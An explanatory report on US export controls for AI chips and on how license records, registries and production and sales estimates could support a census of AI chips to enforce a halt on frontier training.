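# What US Export Licenses and End-Use Checks Show About Where AI Chips Are

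## US controls on AI chips and the idea of a compute census

US export controls on AI chips determine which foreign buyers may obtain the processors used for advanced AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses and polices exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, introduced the controls in October 2022 and has revised them many times since. Administering them produces license files, customs filings, inventory reports from data centers, and notes from US officials' visits to foreign buyers.

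A compute census would count the world's AI chips by type, holder and location ("compute" means computing power). One reason to want a census is that governments may someday decide to halt the training of the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Training these models takes many thousands of chips, so a government would need to know where the chips are to enforce a halt or check that another government was complying with one. Export control records are a natural place to start because they already exist and many of them name a chip, a buyer and an address.

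### From the designer to the data center

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models. Both tasks consist largely of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the chip does many of those multiplications at the same time. Analysts often compare computing power using Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022. They state it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same amount.

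Nvidia designed the H100 but does not manufacture it. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, etches the circuits onto silicon wafers. The online *H100 white paper* lists the process as TSMC's 4N and the transistor count as 80 billion. A packager mounts the finished silicon next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korean makers. Server makers build the packaged chips into computers, often eight to a machine, and a data center operator installs hundreds or thousands of those machines and wires them together.

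Most of these steps happen outside the United States. Most foundry work and advanced packaging happens in Taiwan, and server makers assemble machines there, in Mexico, in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. An "American" chip bought by a Malaysian data center may therefore travel from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States, in which case it was never a US export in the ordinary sense.

### Licenses, reexports and chips made abroad

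BIS controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include a list of controlled goods. Each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips come under ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them come under 4A090. A license is BIS's permission for a particular party to send specified items to a specified recipient. Not every controlled item needs a license for every destination, and some shipments can go under a license exception, which lets the sender ship without applying if it meets set conditions.

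The regulations cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export leaves the United States. BIS's *Reexport* (2016) defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another, and a stopover on the way does not count as the destination. Under *Transfer (in-country)* (2016), an in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. Suppose a dealer in California ships a server to Singapore, the buyer there ships it on to Malaysia, and the Malaysian buyer sells it to the company next door. These are an export, a reexport and an in-country transfer, and BIS can require a license for any of them. The last sale crosses no border, so there is no customs record of it.

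BIS also claims authority over chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, through the foreign direct product rule. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a chip made abroad is subject to the EAR if it falls in a listed category, such as 3A090, and meets either of two conditions. The first is that the chip is the direct product of certain technology or software under US control. The second is that it was made in a plant that is itself the product of US technology, or that has a "major component" that is. A major component is equipment essential to production, including testing machines.

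The equipment test gives the rule much of its reach because chip factories depend on a handful of toolmakers. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* lists among them the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, along with ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Every leading foundry uses the American machines. In June 2026, BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software that its German subsidiaries had produced with equipment derived from US technology, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The end users were Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, or its affiliates. A sister rule applies the same logic to sales involving such listed companies, so Bosch had needed US licenses even though the goods were made in Germany. BIS partly attributed the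 failure to a compliance team that was too small to absorb the rule when it appeared in 2020.

In the text current in November 2024, the version of the rule for AI chips applied when the seller had "knowledge" that the chip was bound for one of a set of listed countries, or for a company headquartered in Macau or in a D:5 country. (D:5 is the EAR's group of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.) The scope is now worldwide, and BIS kept it so in its latest revision, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip can be subject to the EAR without requiring a license, as BIS states in the rule's opening paragraph. For example, an H100 in Paris is subject to the EAR but may have got there without anyone filing a license application.

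### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips to control, BIS needs a number for how powerful a chip is. The number is total processing performance, or TPP, and its definition comes from the rule of October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the figure on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels that advantage. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest resulting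 TPP counts.

Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with an asterisk noting that the figure assumes sparsity. This technique exploits a pattern of zeros in the data and, as Nvidia explains elsewhere, doubles the standard rate. BIS counts only dense operations, which don't use sparsity, so calculating TPP from the listed figure would give twice the correct value. The dense rate is half of 3,958, or 1,979, and multiplying it by the bit length of 8 gives 15,832, or about 15,800 TPP. The 16-bit rate is 1,979 with sparsity and about 990 without, and 990 × 16 is also roughly 15,800.

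A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090 whatever its other features, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. Less powerful chips can also fall under the entry if their performance per square millimeter of silicon is high enough.

A census can calculate TPP from model names and quantities, without testing any chips, and can add chips of different makes into one total. But TPP leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia's later H200 has the same TPP as the H100, though its larger memory makes it better at running large models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the H20, which Nvidia made for China, has fewer cores than the H100 but keeps fast memory suited to running models. A count in TPP alone would therefore understate what a warehouse of H20s can do.

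### The controls from October 2022 to November 2026

The Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, tabulates the changes up to September 2025, and Miller & Chevalier carry the account to July 2026. In outline:

- October 2022: BIS required licenses to send the most powerful AI chips, Nvidia's A100 and H100 among them, to China.
- January 2023: BIS extended the controls to Macau.
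- October 2023: BIS rewrote the thresholds around TPP, which caught the A800 and H800 that Nvidia had adapted for China by slowing the links between chips, and widened the license requirement to more countries and to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country wherever they operate.
- October 2024: BIS opened its validated end-user program to data centers, so that a vetted foreign site could receive chips without a license for each shipment.
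- December 2024: BIS put China-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory.
- January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required authorization for AI chip exports worldwide, and a day later a separate rule on the checks that foundries and packagers must make on their customers.
- April 2025: The Trump administration restricted sales of further chips, including the H20.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and stopped short of enforcing it.
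- August 2025: BIS approved the H20 and a comparable AMD chip for sale in China, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.
- January 2026: BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China, which, as the law firm Pillsbury explains, carried out President Trump's decision of the month before to allow sales of the H200.
- July 2026: BIS eased its controls for the United Arab Emirates.
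- November 2026: BIS required licenses for chips bound for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, added a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

"Large amounts" in the November 2026 rule means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that is about 758 H100s, a small installation for frontier training. Searches of these documents are affected by a change in terms: since an executive order of 2026, BIS has written "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where it used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

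### Counting chips with records made for another purpose

BIS wrote all of these rules to keep chips from certain buyers. In the November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS says the aim is to prevent "certain foreign actors" from using computing power based on US technology to threaten US security. BIS can pursue that aim without counting every chip. An official who is satisfied that a shipment is going to a harmless buyer can stop checking, and a well-designed control will let most shipments pass with as little paperwork as possible. For a census, however, missing a chip in a lawful data center in Texas is as much of an error as missing a smuggled one in Shenzhen, and there may be far more unrecorded chips in lawful data centers than smuggled ones.

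Frequent policy changes also make license files harder to compare over time. In 2024, a delivery of H100s to a non-Chinese company in Kuala Lumpur did not need a license, because Malaysia was not on the list of destinations that required one. The same delivery in December 2026 would need one, unless the buyer belonged to a US-headquartered group. The difference in the files would reflect a change in US policy, not in the number of chips in Malaysia.

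Export control records are made to deny chips to some buyers. How well they can be used to count chips everywhere depends partly on which chips have any record at all and partly on how much a given record proves. The evidence falls into three levels of strength.

The weakest evidence is a record that someone shipped the chip. A customs filing or a supplier's invoice can show that one party sent another a stated quantity on a given date. It cannot show what the recipient did next, and a buyer who intends to resell the chips in a forbidden country will still produce valid shipping papers. A license on its own doesn't even show that anything was shipped, only what BIS allowed. Applicants must attach a purchase order and state the total TPP, according to the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile, and BIS generally caps the licensed quantity at the number on the order. But the buyer may later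 take fewer chips, or none.

A report that a chip has been installed is better evidence of where it is. The operator of a data center, or the company that supplied it, tells the government how many chips of a given type are running at a certain address. This shows where the chips ended up, and if the operator repeats the report, it can also show later arrivals and removals. The government is still relying on someone's word, however, and the figures can be wrong because an operator copies last quarter's numbers to hide something or honestly loses track of machines sent back for repair.

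The strongest evidence of a chip's location is a physical check, in which an official goes to the site and finds the chip there. The check only confirms where the chip was that day, since servers can be moved the following week. An official who only counts cabinets also hasn't verified the chips, because H100s sit inside closed servers, eight to a server. Physical checks require staff, travel and a host who allows access, and the Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed buyers in China, the country for which the United States first wrote the controls.

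## What a census would need to record before a halt

Several published proposals to halt or cap frontier training would require governments to declare chips. The most detailed comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP, the usual measure of a run's size) and monitor those above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover runs of that size. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same limits.

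### Who would have to declare, and when

The MIRI draft requires declaring any set of AI chips that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount on 16 H100s. Chips belong to one set if they share a location, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a job. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the requirement would affect few private individuals. The computing limit in the November 2026 US rule on remote access is about 47 times as high.

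Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers "where available" and how they are connected. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials certified its destruction. The timetable in the draft's appendix runs past 120 days. Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents would be under monitoring on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but the rest could take up to two years.

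*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. Only three set a cluster size at which oversight begins, and the two besides the MIRI draft set it higher. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, starts at 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is about 100 H100s at the chip's 16-bit speed. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* starts at 10¹⁸, or about 1,000 H100s.

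Papers on verification tend to focus on method and leave the number to negotiators. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a registry in which owners list their chips and locations and every sale triggers an update. They add a registry of data centers, including those that have no AI chips but could house them later. The threshold for listing a data center might be 1 megawatt of power, roughly 1,000 H100s, which would cover thousands to tens of thousands of sites. They think governments could set up either registry in under a year. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes starting with unique chip identifiers and a registry, then adding chain-of-custody rules.

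### Current stock and the fields that describe it

Sales records are the easiest source for such a register, but a halt applies to the chips that exist on the day it begins. Suppose a cloud company bought 8,000 H100s in 2024 and has since sold 3,000 to a reseller, moved 2,000 abroad and scrapped 100. The supplier's ledger still lists 8,000 chips at the original address, where 2,900 remain. An inspector with only the ledger would not know where to find the other 5,000 working chips.

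Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new production would not be enough, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. This is their reply to the objection that chipmakers are producing so many new chips that the old ones will soon hardly matter. If the world stock doubles, a hidden cluster's share of it halves, but the cluster can still train the same model. They would test the declarations against several years of sales records from chipmakers and server vendors, which seems the right use for those records.

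A usable census entry needs at least these fields:

| Field | What a halt needs it for |
|---|---|
| Chip model and number | Calculating computing power and memory |
| Owner | Matching the entry to sales records |
| Operator | Knowing who can switch the chips off |
| Site | Sending an inspector |
| Networking | Judging whether the chips can train one model together |
| Date | Knowing how old the information is |
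| Evidence | Telling a shipping paper from an operator's report or a physical check |

The number of chips is easy to get wrong because computing hardware comes in nested units. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) distinguishes the chip, the circuit board that carries it, the server that holds several boards, and the cluster of servers. "100 units" could mean 100 chips, 800 chips in eight-chip servers, or 7,200 chips in Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The chip model also matters because it determines memory as well as speed. Ten Nvidia H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, would exceed the MIRI draft's memory limit but stay well under its computing limit.

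Owner and site need separate fields because knowing one often doesn't reveal the other. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million (78 percent) of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalog of data centers accounts for only 15 percent. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a government with legal powers could locate many more chips, but it would have to do that separately from tracing owners. A cloud company may also rent its building from one firm and its chips from another.

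### How many chips could go missing

How accurate the census must be depends on what a government wants to prevent. One possible aim is to stop anyone from secretly repeating a recent frontier training run. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a later clarification that this figure includes the training done after the initial stage.

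Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of a chip's peak 8-bit speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. For an H100 that is about 990 trillion operations a second, so the run needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (990 trillion a second × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 1.17 million H100-days

Spread over 90 days, that would take about 13,000 H100s. If each of the world's 20.2 million chips counts as one H100, those 13,000 are 0.06 percent of the stock. A less efficient operator, working with 16-bit numbers at 40 percent of peak speed, would need about 32,500, which is still only 0.16 percent.

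The largest models probably took more operations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong post, gives an outside guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest of 2026, which serves here as a high case. The table uses the 8-bit assumptions throughout.

| Training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Share of world stock | H100s needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (the MIRI draft's ban) | 130 | 0.0006% | 32 |
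| 10²⁶ (upper limit for most 2026 Claude models) | 13,000 | 0.06% | 3,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ (guess for the largest 2026 models) | 169,000 | 0.8% | 42,000 |

A census that found 99 percent of the world's chips would miss about 202,000, enough for fifteen simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations. Whether that matters depends on who has them. Nobody could train a frontier model on chips scattered in twos and threes across university departments without first collecting or connecting them, but the census would have failed if one government had all the missing chips in a single building. The accuracy target should therefore be the largest number of connected chips that any one party could hold without being counted, rather than an overall percentage.

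The target also gets harder to meet as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a given capability fall to a third each year. On that trend, the figure of 13,000 H100s would fall to about 4,300 after one year and 1,400 after two. This is why their draft also restricts AI research, which would slow the decline if the restrictions worked. backslashN sees the low Claude figure as a problem for other plans too, including AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 while making AI research public. As backslashN understands it, publication was supposed to be safe because governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit the results.

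The MIRI draft also leaves 90 days between updates of the register, long enough for 13,000 chips that disappear just after an update to finish a 10²⁶-operation run. The 14-day notice for transfers would not reveal chips that owners move without giving notice.

### Comparisons with arms control

Nuclear inspectors have had to decide how much material may go missing for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, uses a "significant quantity": the approximate amount with which it cannot exclude the possibility of someone making a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. At each site, inspectors compare the books with what is physically there, and the difference is the "material unaccounted for":

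opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

The same sum works for a data center. If it starts with 5,000 chips, receives 1,000, ships out 400 and then counts 5,570, 30 chips are unaccounted for. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they are whole objects and the difference should be zero. At a plant that processes plutonium, the totals never match exactly because scales have errors and some material sticks in the pipes.

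The idea of a significant quantity transfers less well to chips. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. Chips also have no critical mass, since a smaller number can do the same training more slowly. The 13,000 H100s in the example are therefore a significant quantity only for one size of training run, one deadline and the algorithms of 2026.

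More fundamentally, someone has to take declared plutonium out of storage or civilian use to make a bomb, whereas a data center operator can run a banned training job on declared chips without moving any of them, and the accounts will still balance. The MIRI draft therefore combines its register with continuous monitoring of how the chips are used. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes a lighter version in which companies report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and outside auditors check the reports. Checks on use also depend on a good count because, as he notes, a company could evade almost any such scheme by doing the prohibited work on compute that nobody is effectively monitoring.

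New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty in force from 2011 to February 2026, is the closer model for counting separate objects. The two sides assigned a unique identifier to every missile and heavy bomber the treaty covered, exchanged lists twice a year and reported changes in between. An inspector at a base could read an identifier and compare it with the list. Chip inspectors could check serial numbers in a similar way, without reading them all. If they opened 300 servers chosen at random from a large register and found every one as declared, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the entries were false.

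However, a sample drawn from the register cannot reveal a server that nobody registered. New START had the same limitation, but it covered at most 800 launchers and bombers on each side, all in military hands, and satellites could watch the bases. There are millions of chips, and private companies buy, rent and resell them. Scher and colleagues cite other precedents, including the 97 declared chemical weapons production facilities and the more than 700 nuclear facilities that the IAEA monitors. Even the data center registry with a 1-megawatt floor would probably be several times as long. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that precedent shows such provisions are feasible, not that they will work for AI.

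### Counting only the large sites

Given these difficulties, a government might reasonably consider leaving small sites out of the census. Sites large enough for frontier training are relatively few. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts. The estimate is old and probably too low, but a list of one or two thousand sites is still manageable. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty offers some support for this approach, since it left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

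A site with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 117 days, so a census that counted only larger sites would miss some able to repeat most of the 2026 Claude runs in four months. If the threshold were 1,000 H100s, the largest uncounted site would need more than three years for the same run. That would be adequate for a while, but if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a run begun at such a site two years into the halt could reach the same capability in about 130 days.

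Several small sites could also share a training job. Together, thirteen sites with 1,000 H100s each have the computing power for a 90-day run, although slow connections between them would reduce their efficiency. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats such distributed training as one of the main ways around a limit on cluster size. It considers capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size limit, and suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Either a memory cap or a lower size limit would bring smaller clusters back into the count.

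A government also cannot assume that it will find every large site. In the test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, software searching satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and none of the operators was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if operators did try, hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could not be ruled out. Counting only the best-known AI companies would miss even more. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the leading developers together probably account for less than half of the world's AI compute.

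Counting large sites first still makes sense because it would quickly bring a large part of the stock under control, which might be enough for a halt of a few months. For a longer halt, a government would also need to know how many chips are elsewhere, which it cannot work out from a list of large sites without an independent estimate of the total number.

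## Estimating how many AI chips exist and who holds them

Outsiders can estimate the number of AI chips from the capacity of the few scarce production steps that limit output, or by dividing sellers' revenue by average chip price. Epoch AI, which publishes the most detailed public estimates, uses both methods. The *Methodology* for its sales data gives a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, including more than 10 million in 2025. That total seems to run to about the end of 2025. Sales have grown quickly since then, and the stock at the end of 2026 is probably closer to 55 million H100-equivalents.

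### Counting from packaging and memory

An AI chip's three main inputs are processor silicon, high-bandwidth memory and packaging, and silicon was the least scarce of them in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12 percent of the world's advanced silicon wafers, but over 90 percent of its advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Packaging is therefore a better starting point than wafers for estimating how many AI chips exist, since most advanced wafers become phone and computer processors.

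Nearly all high-end AI chips go through CoWoS, TSMC's packaging process. TSMC sets processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a connecting layer, builds many such packages on one 300-millimeter wafer, and cuts the wafer up. The estimate is then:

chips = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × share that work (the yield)

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch relies on analysts' figures of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. If capacity rose steadily between the midpoints of those ranges, it averaged 53,750 wafers a month, or 645,000 over 2025. Chips enter packaging about eight weeks before they ship, so those shipped in 2025 entered packaging slightly earlier, when capacity was lower. Epoch estimates the capacity available for them at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.

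Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip components data explains that the number of packages per wafer depends on their size. Nvidia's B200 has two dies, each close to the largest that chipmaking machines can print (26 by 33 millimeters), and eight memory stacks of 11 by 11 millimeters. With four stacks on each side, the package takes up about 55 by 52 millimeters. Sixteen packages of this size fit on a wafer in a simple grid, or perhaps 15 with gaps between them. The H100 and H200 have one die each, and about 29 fit on a wafer.

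Epoch assumes yields of 95 to 99 percent for the older kind of CoWoS and somewhat lower yields for the newer kind used in the B200. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reports yields above 98 percent for this year. For 2025, 96 percent is a reasonable middle value.

Epoch attributes about 377,000 of the 2025 wafers to Nvidia. Suppose that four-fifths of them went to the Blackwell generation (the B200 and the similar B300) and the rest to the older Hopper generation (the H200 and H20):

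- Blackwell: 302,000 wafers × 15 × 0.96 ≈ 4.3 million chips
- Hopper: 75,000 wafers × 29 × 0.96 ≈ 2.1 million chips

That makes about 6.4 million chips. A Blackwell chip counts as roughly 2.5 H100s, so Nvidia's output for the year was at most about 13 million H100-equivalents. The actual figure is somewhat lower because the H20 is much weaker than an H100.

Nvidia's memory use provides a check on this. Epoch estimates that Nvidia used $24.3 billion of high-bandwidth memory in 2025. At $15 a gigabyte, the middle of the usual price range, that is 1.6 billion gigabytes. The 6.4 million chips would need about 1.3 billion, if Blackwell chips averaged 240 gigabytes and Hoppers 120. Nvidia was also stockpiling memory, so the two figures are compatible. Memory became the tighter limit in the last quarter, when the four designers took 97 percent of the world's supply but only 84 percent of CoWoS capacity.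 An estimate for 2026 based on packaging alone could therefore be too high.

Epoch derives the 377,000-wafer figure from Nvidia's sales and inventory, so it cannot independently confirm those sales. Total capacity is separate evidence, as are other analysts' estimates of Nvidia's wafer use, which are close to Epoch's. For 2024, for example, JP Morgan estimated 192,000 wafers and Epoch estimated 187,000.

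The wafer figures for 2026 are further apart. UBS estimated Nvidia's demand at 678,000 wafers, as Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA's CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*. The trade paper DigiTimes put Nvidia's bookings at 800,000 to 850,000, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. At 15 packages a wafer and the same yield, these figures imply 9.8 to 12.2 million chips, though some will ship in 2027.

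Counting only TSMC's lines will also become less reliable. TrendForce (2026) relays an estimate that TSMC's capacity could reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, with another 50,000 to 60,000 at outside packaging companies. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of 200,000 a month at TSMC alone in 2027. Some of those wafers will not become AI chips. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to take a larger share of CoWoS in 2027 because of demand for processors that support AI agents.

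### Counting from revenue

Nvidia's data center division took in about $200 billion in 2025. About 80 to 85 percent of the division's revenue comes from computing hardware and related services, and the rest comes from networking. Subtracting networking and a small amount for software and cloud services leaves about $160 billion. Dividing that by an average price of $35,000 per chip gives 4.6 million chips. An average price of $30,000 would give 5.3 million, and $40,000 would give 4 million.

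These figures are well below the packaging estimate of 6.4 million, largely because Nvidia packaged many chips in 2025 that it did not sell. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of the year. Nvidia had also written off an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 H20s after the United States restricted their sale in April, although it had packaged some of those in 2024. Unsold and half-finished Blackwell chips could account for much of the remaining difference.

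Nvidia has disclosed enough to test the revenue method. It reported shipping 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Its slide listed 6 million Blackwells because it counted each of the two dies in a package as a chip. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The model's total was only 2 percent too low, but its Blackwell figure was 15 percent too low, and Blackwells account for most of the combined computing power.

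Custom chips are harder to count because they have no public price. Google designs its TPUs and buys them from Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture. Epoch estimates what Google paid Broadcom (about $12 billion in 2025) and divides it by an estimated price per chip, which is the manufacturing cost plus Broadcom's margin. The seventh-generation TPU costs roughly $5,000 to make, so if Broadcom keeps 60 percent of the selling price, Google pays about $12,000. Other analysts' estimates of that price run from $8,000 to $13,000, and a lower price would mean that Google bought more chips for the same total.

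Sales records are a poor guide to where chips are. Nvidia often sells to server makers, so sales broken down by billing address or headquarters are counted under the server maker's country. About 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data. Yet Nvidia estimated that 76 percent of its data center revenue from those customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Identifying the end customer helps only partly, since an American cloud company may install the chips in Malaysia. Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia's filings do not name its large customers, some of which may be resellers.

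### From yearly sales to a working stock

Adding up sales gives the number of chips ever delivered. To get the number still working, a census would update the stock each year:

stock at year-end = stock at start + shipments − failures − retirements

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the total stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and later data raised the estimate to about 20 million. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Dividing 20 million by 3.3 gives a stock of about 6 million at the end of 2024, which implies shipments of about 14 million in 2025.

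New sales have since grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate, 2026 shipments would be about 35 million and the total at the end of the year about 55 million. The range around this extrapolation is wide. The total would be 45 million if 2025 shipments were only 10 million, and 66 million if the whole stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year.

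The 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison are thus probably well under half the current stock. If so, the 13,000 H100s needed for a secret 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations are only about 0.02 percent of the total, which makes them even harder to notice.

Epoch does not subtract failed or retired chips from its estimate. It thinks most chips probably last three to six years and expects retirements to have little effect while sales grow this fast. The yearly shipments implied by the growth rates above support this, but only as long as new chips keep arriving. The table assumes that every chip stops working at the same age.

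| Chip life | Stock at end of 2026 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Stock at end of 2028 if production stops at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 53 | 35 |
| 4 years | 54 | 49 |
| 6 years | 55 | 54 |

Doubling the assumed chip life from three years to six adds only 2 million chips to today's estimate, because nearly all of the computing power is less than two years old. If a halt also stopped chip production, the same change would add 19 million two years later. If 5 percent of the chips in use at the start of 2026 failed during the year, about 1 million would be lost. That loss is small compared with the 35 million new chips, but failures would steadily reduce the total once shipments stopped.

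How long chips last affects the number of physical chips more than their total computing power, because older chips are weaker. Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as about a third of an H100, so a cloud company that retires 300,000 A100s removes only about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Another company may still run a retired chip that was no longer worth its electricity to the first, so a halt would have to account for that chip until it stops working.

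A delivered chip may also be waiting in a warehouse, where inspectors who visit only working data centers would not find it. Epoch estimates that CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, took about three months to put delivered chips into use in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of that year. If the world's suppliers deliver 11 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2026, a five-week delay would leave about 4 million of them uninstalled at the end of the year. A three-month delay would leave all 11 million uninstalled, which is a fifth of the stock.

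### Shares by designer, owner and country

Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI computing power. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5 percent of the total for the companies included. Google followed with 976,000, AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and China's Huawei with 132,000. These proportions are already changing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom has since doubled its shipments of TPU computing power in a single quarter.

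Ownership is also concentrated in a few companies. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google has about a quarter of the computing power that chip designers have sold since 2022, and that TPUs make up about three-quarters of Google's share. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had about 850,000 H100-equivalents, or 4 percent of the world total, and Elon Musk's xAI had about 550,000.

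CoreWeave's power capacity provides a rough check on estimates of how many chips it has. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, had about 864 H100-equivalents for each megawatt of computing equipment in March 2026. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts at the end of 2025 would correspond to about 734,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch estimated that 781,000 were in operation, based on the company's disclosures and the mix of chips on sale.

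Five companies' internal inventories could therefore cover more than two-thirds of the stock. Counting the rest would take much more work. About a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips belongs to owners that Epoch does not list separately. Many of them are probably smaller cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens. If the five companies' share has not changed, the other 29 percent of the stock amounts to about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

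Epoch AI also assigns ownership without strict legal or financial criteria, according to its *FAQ*, and credits xAI with all of a data center that xAI owns jointly with investors. The owner of the chips is not necessarily their user. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from the large cloud companies, which is one reason it launched a separate database of chip users, announced in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

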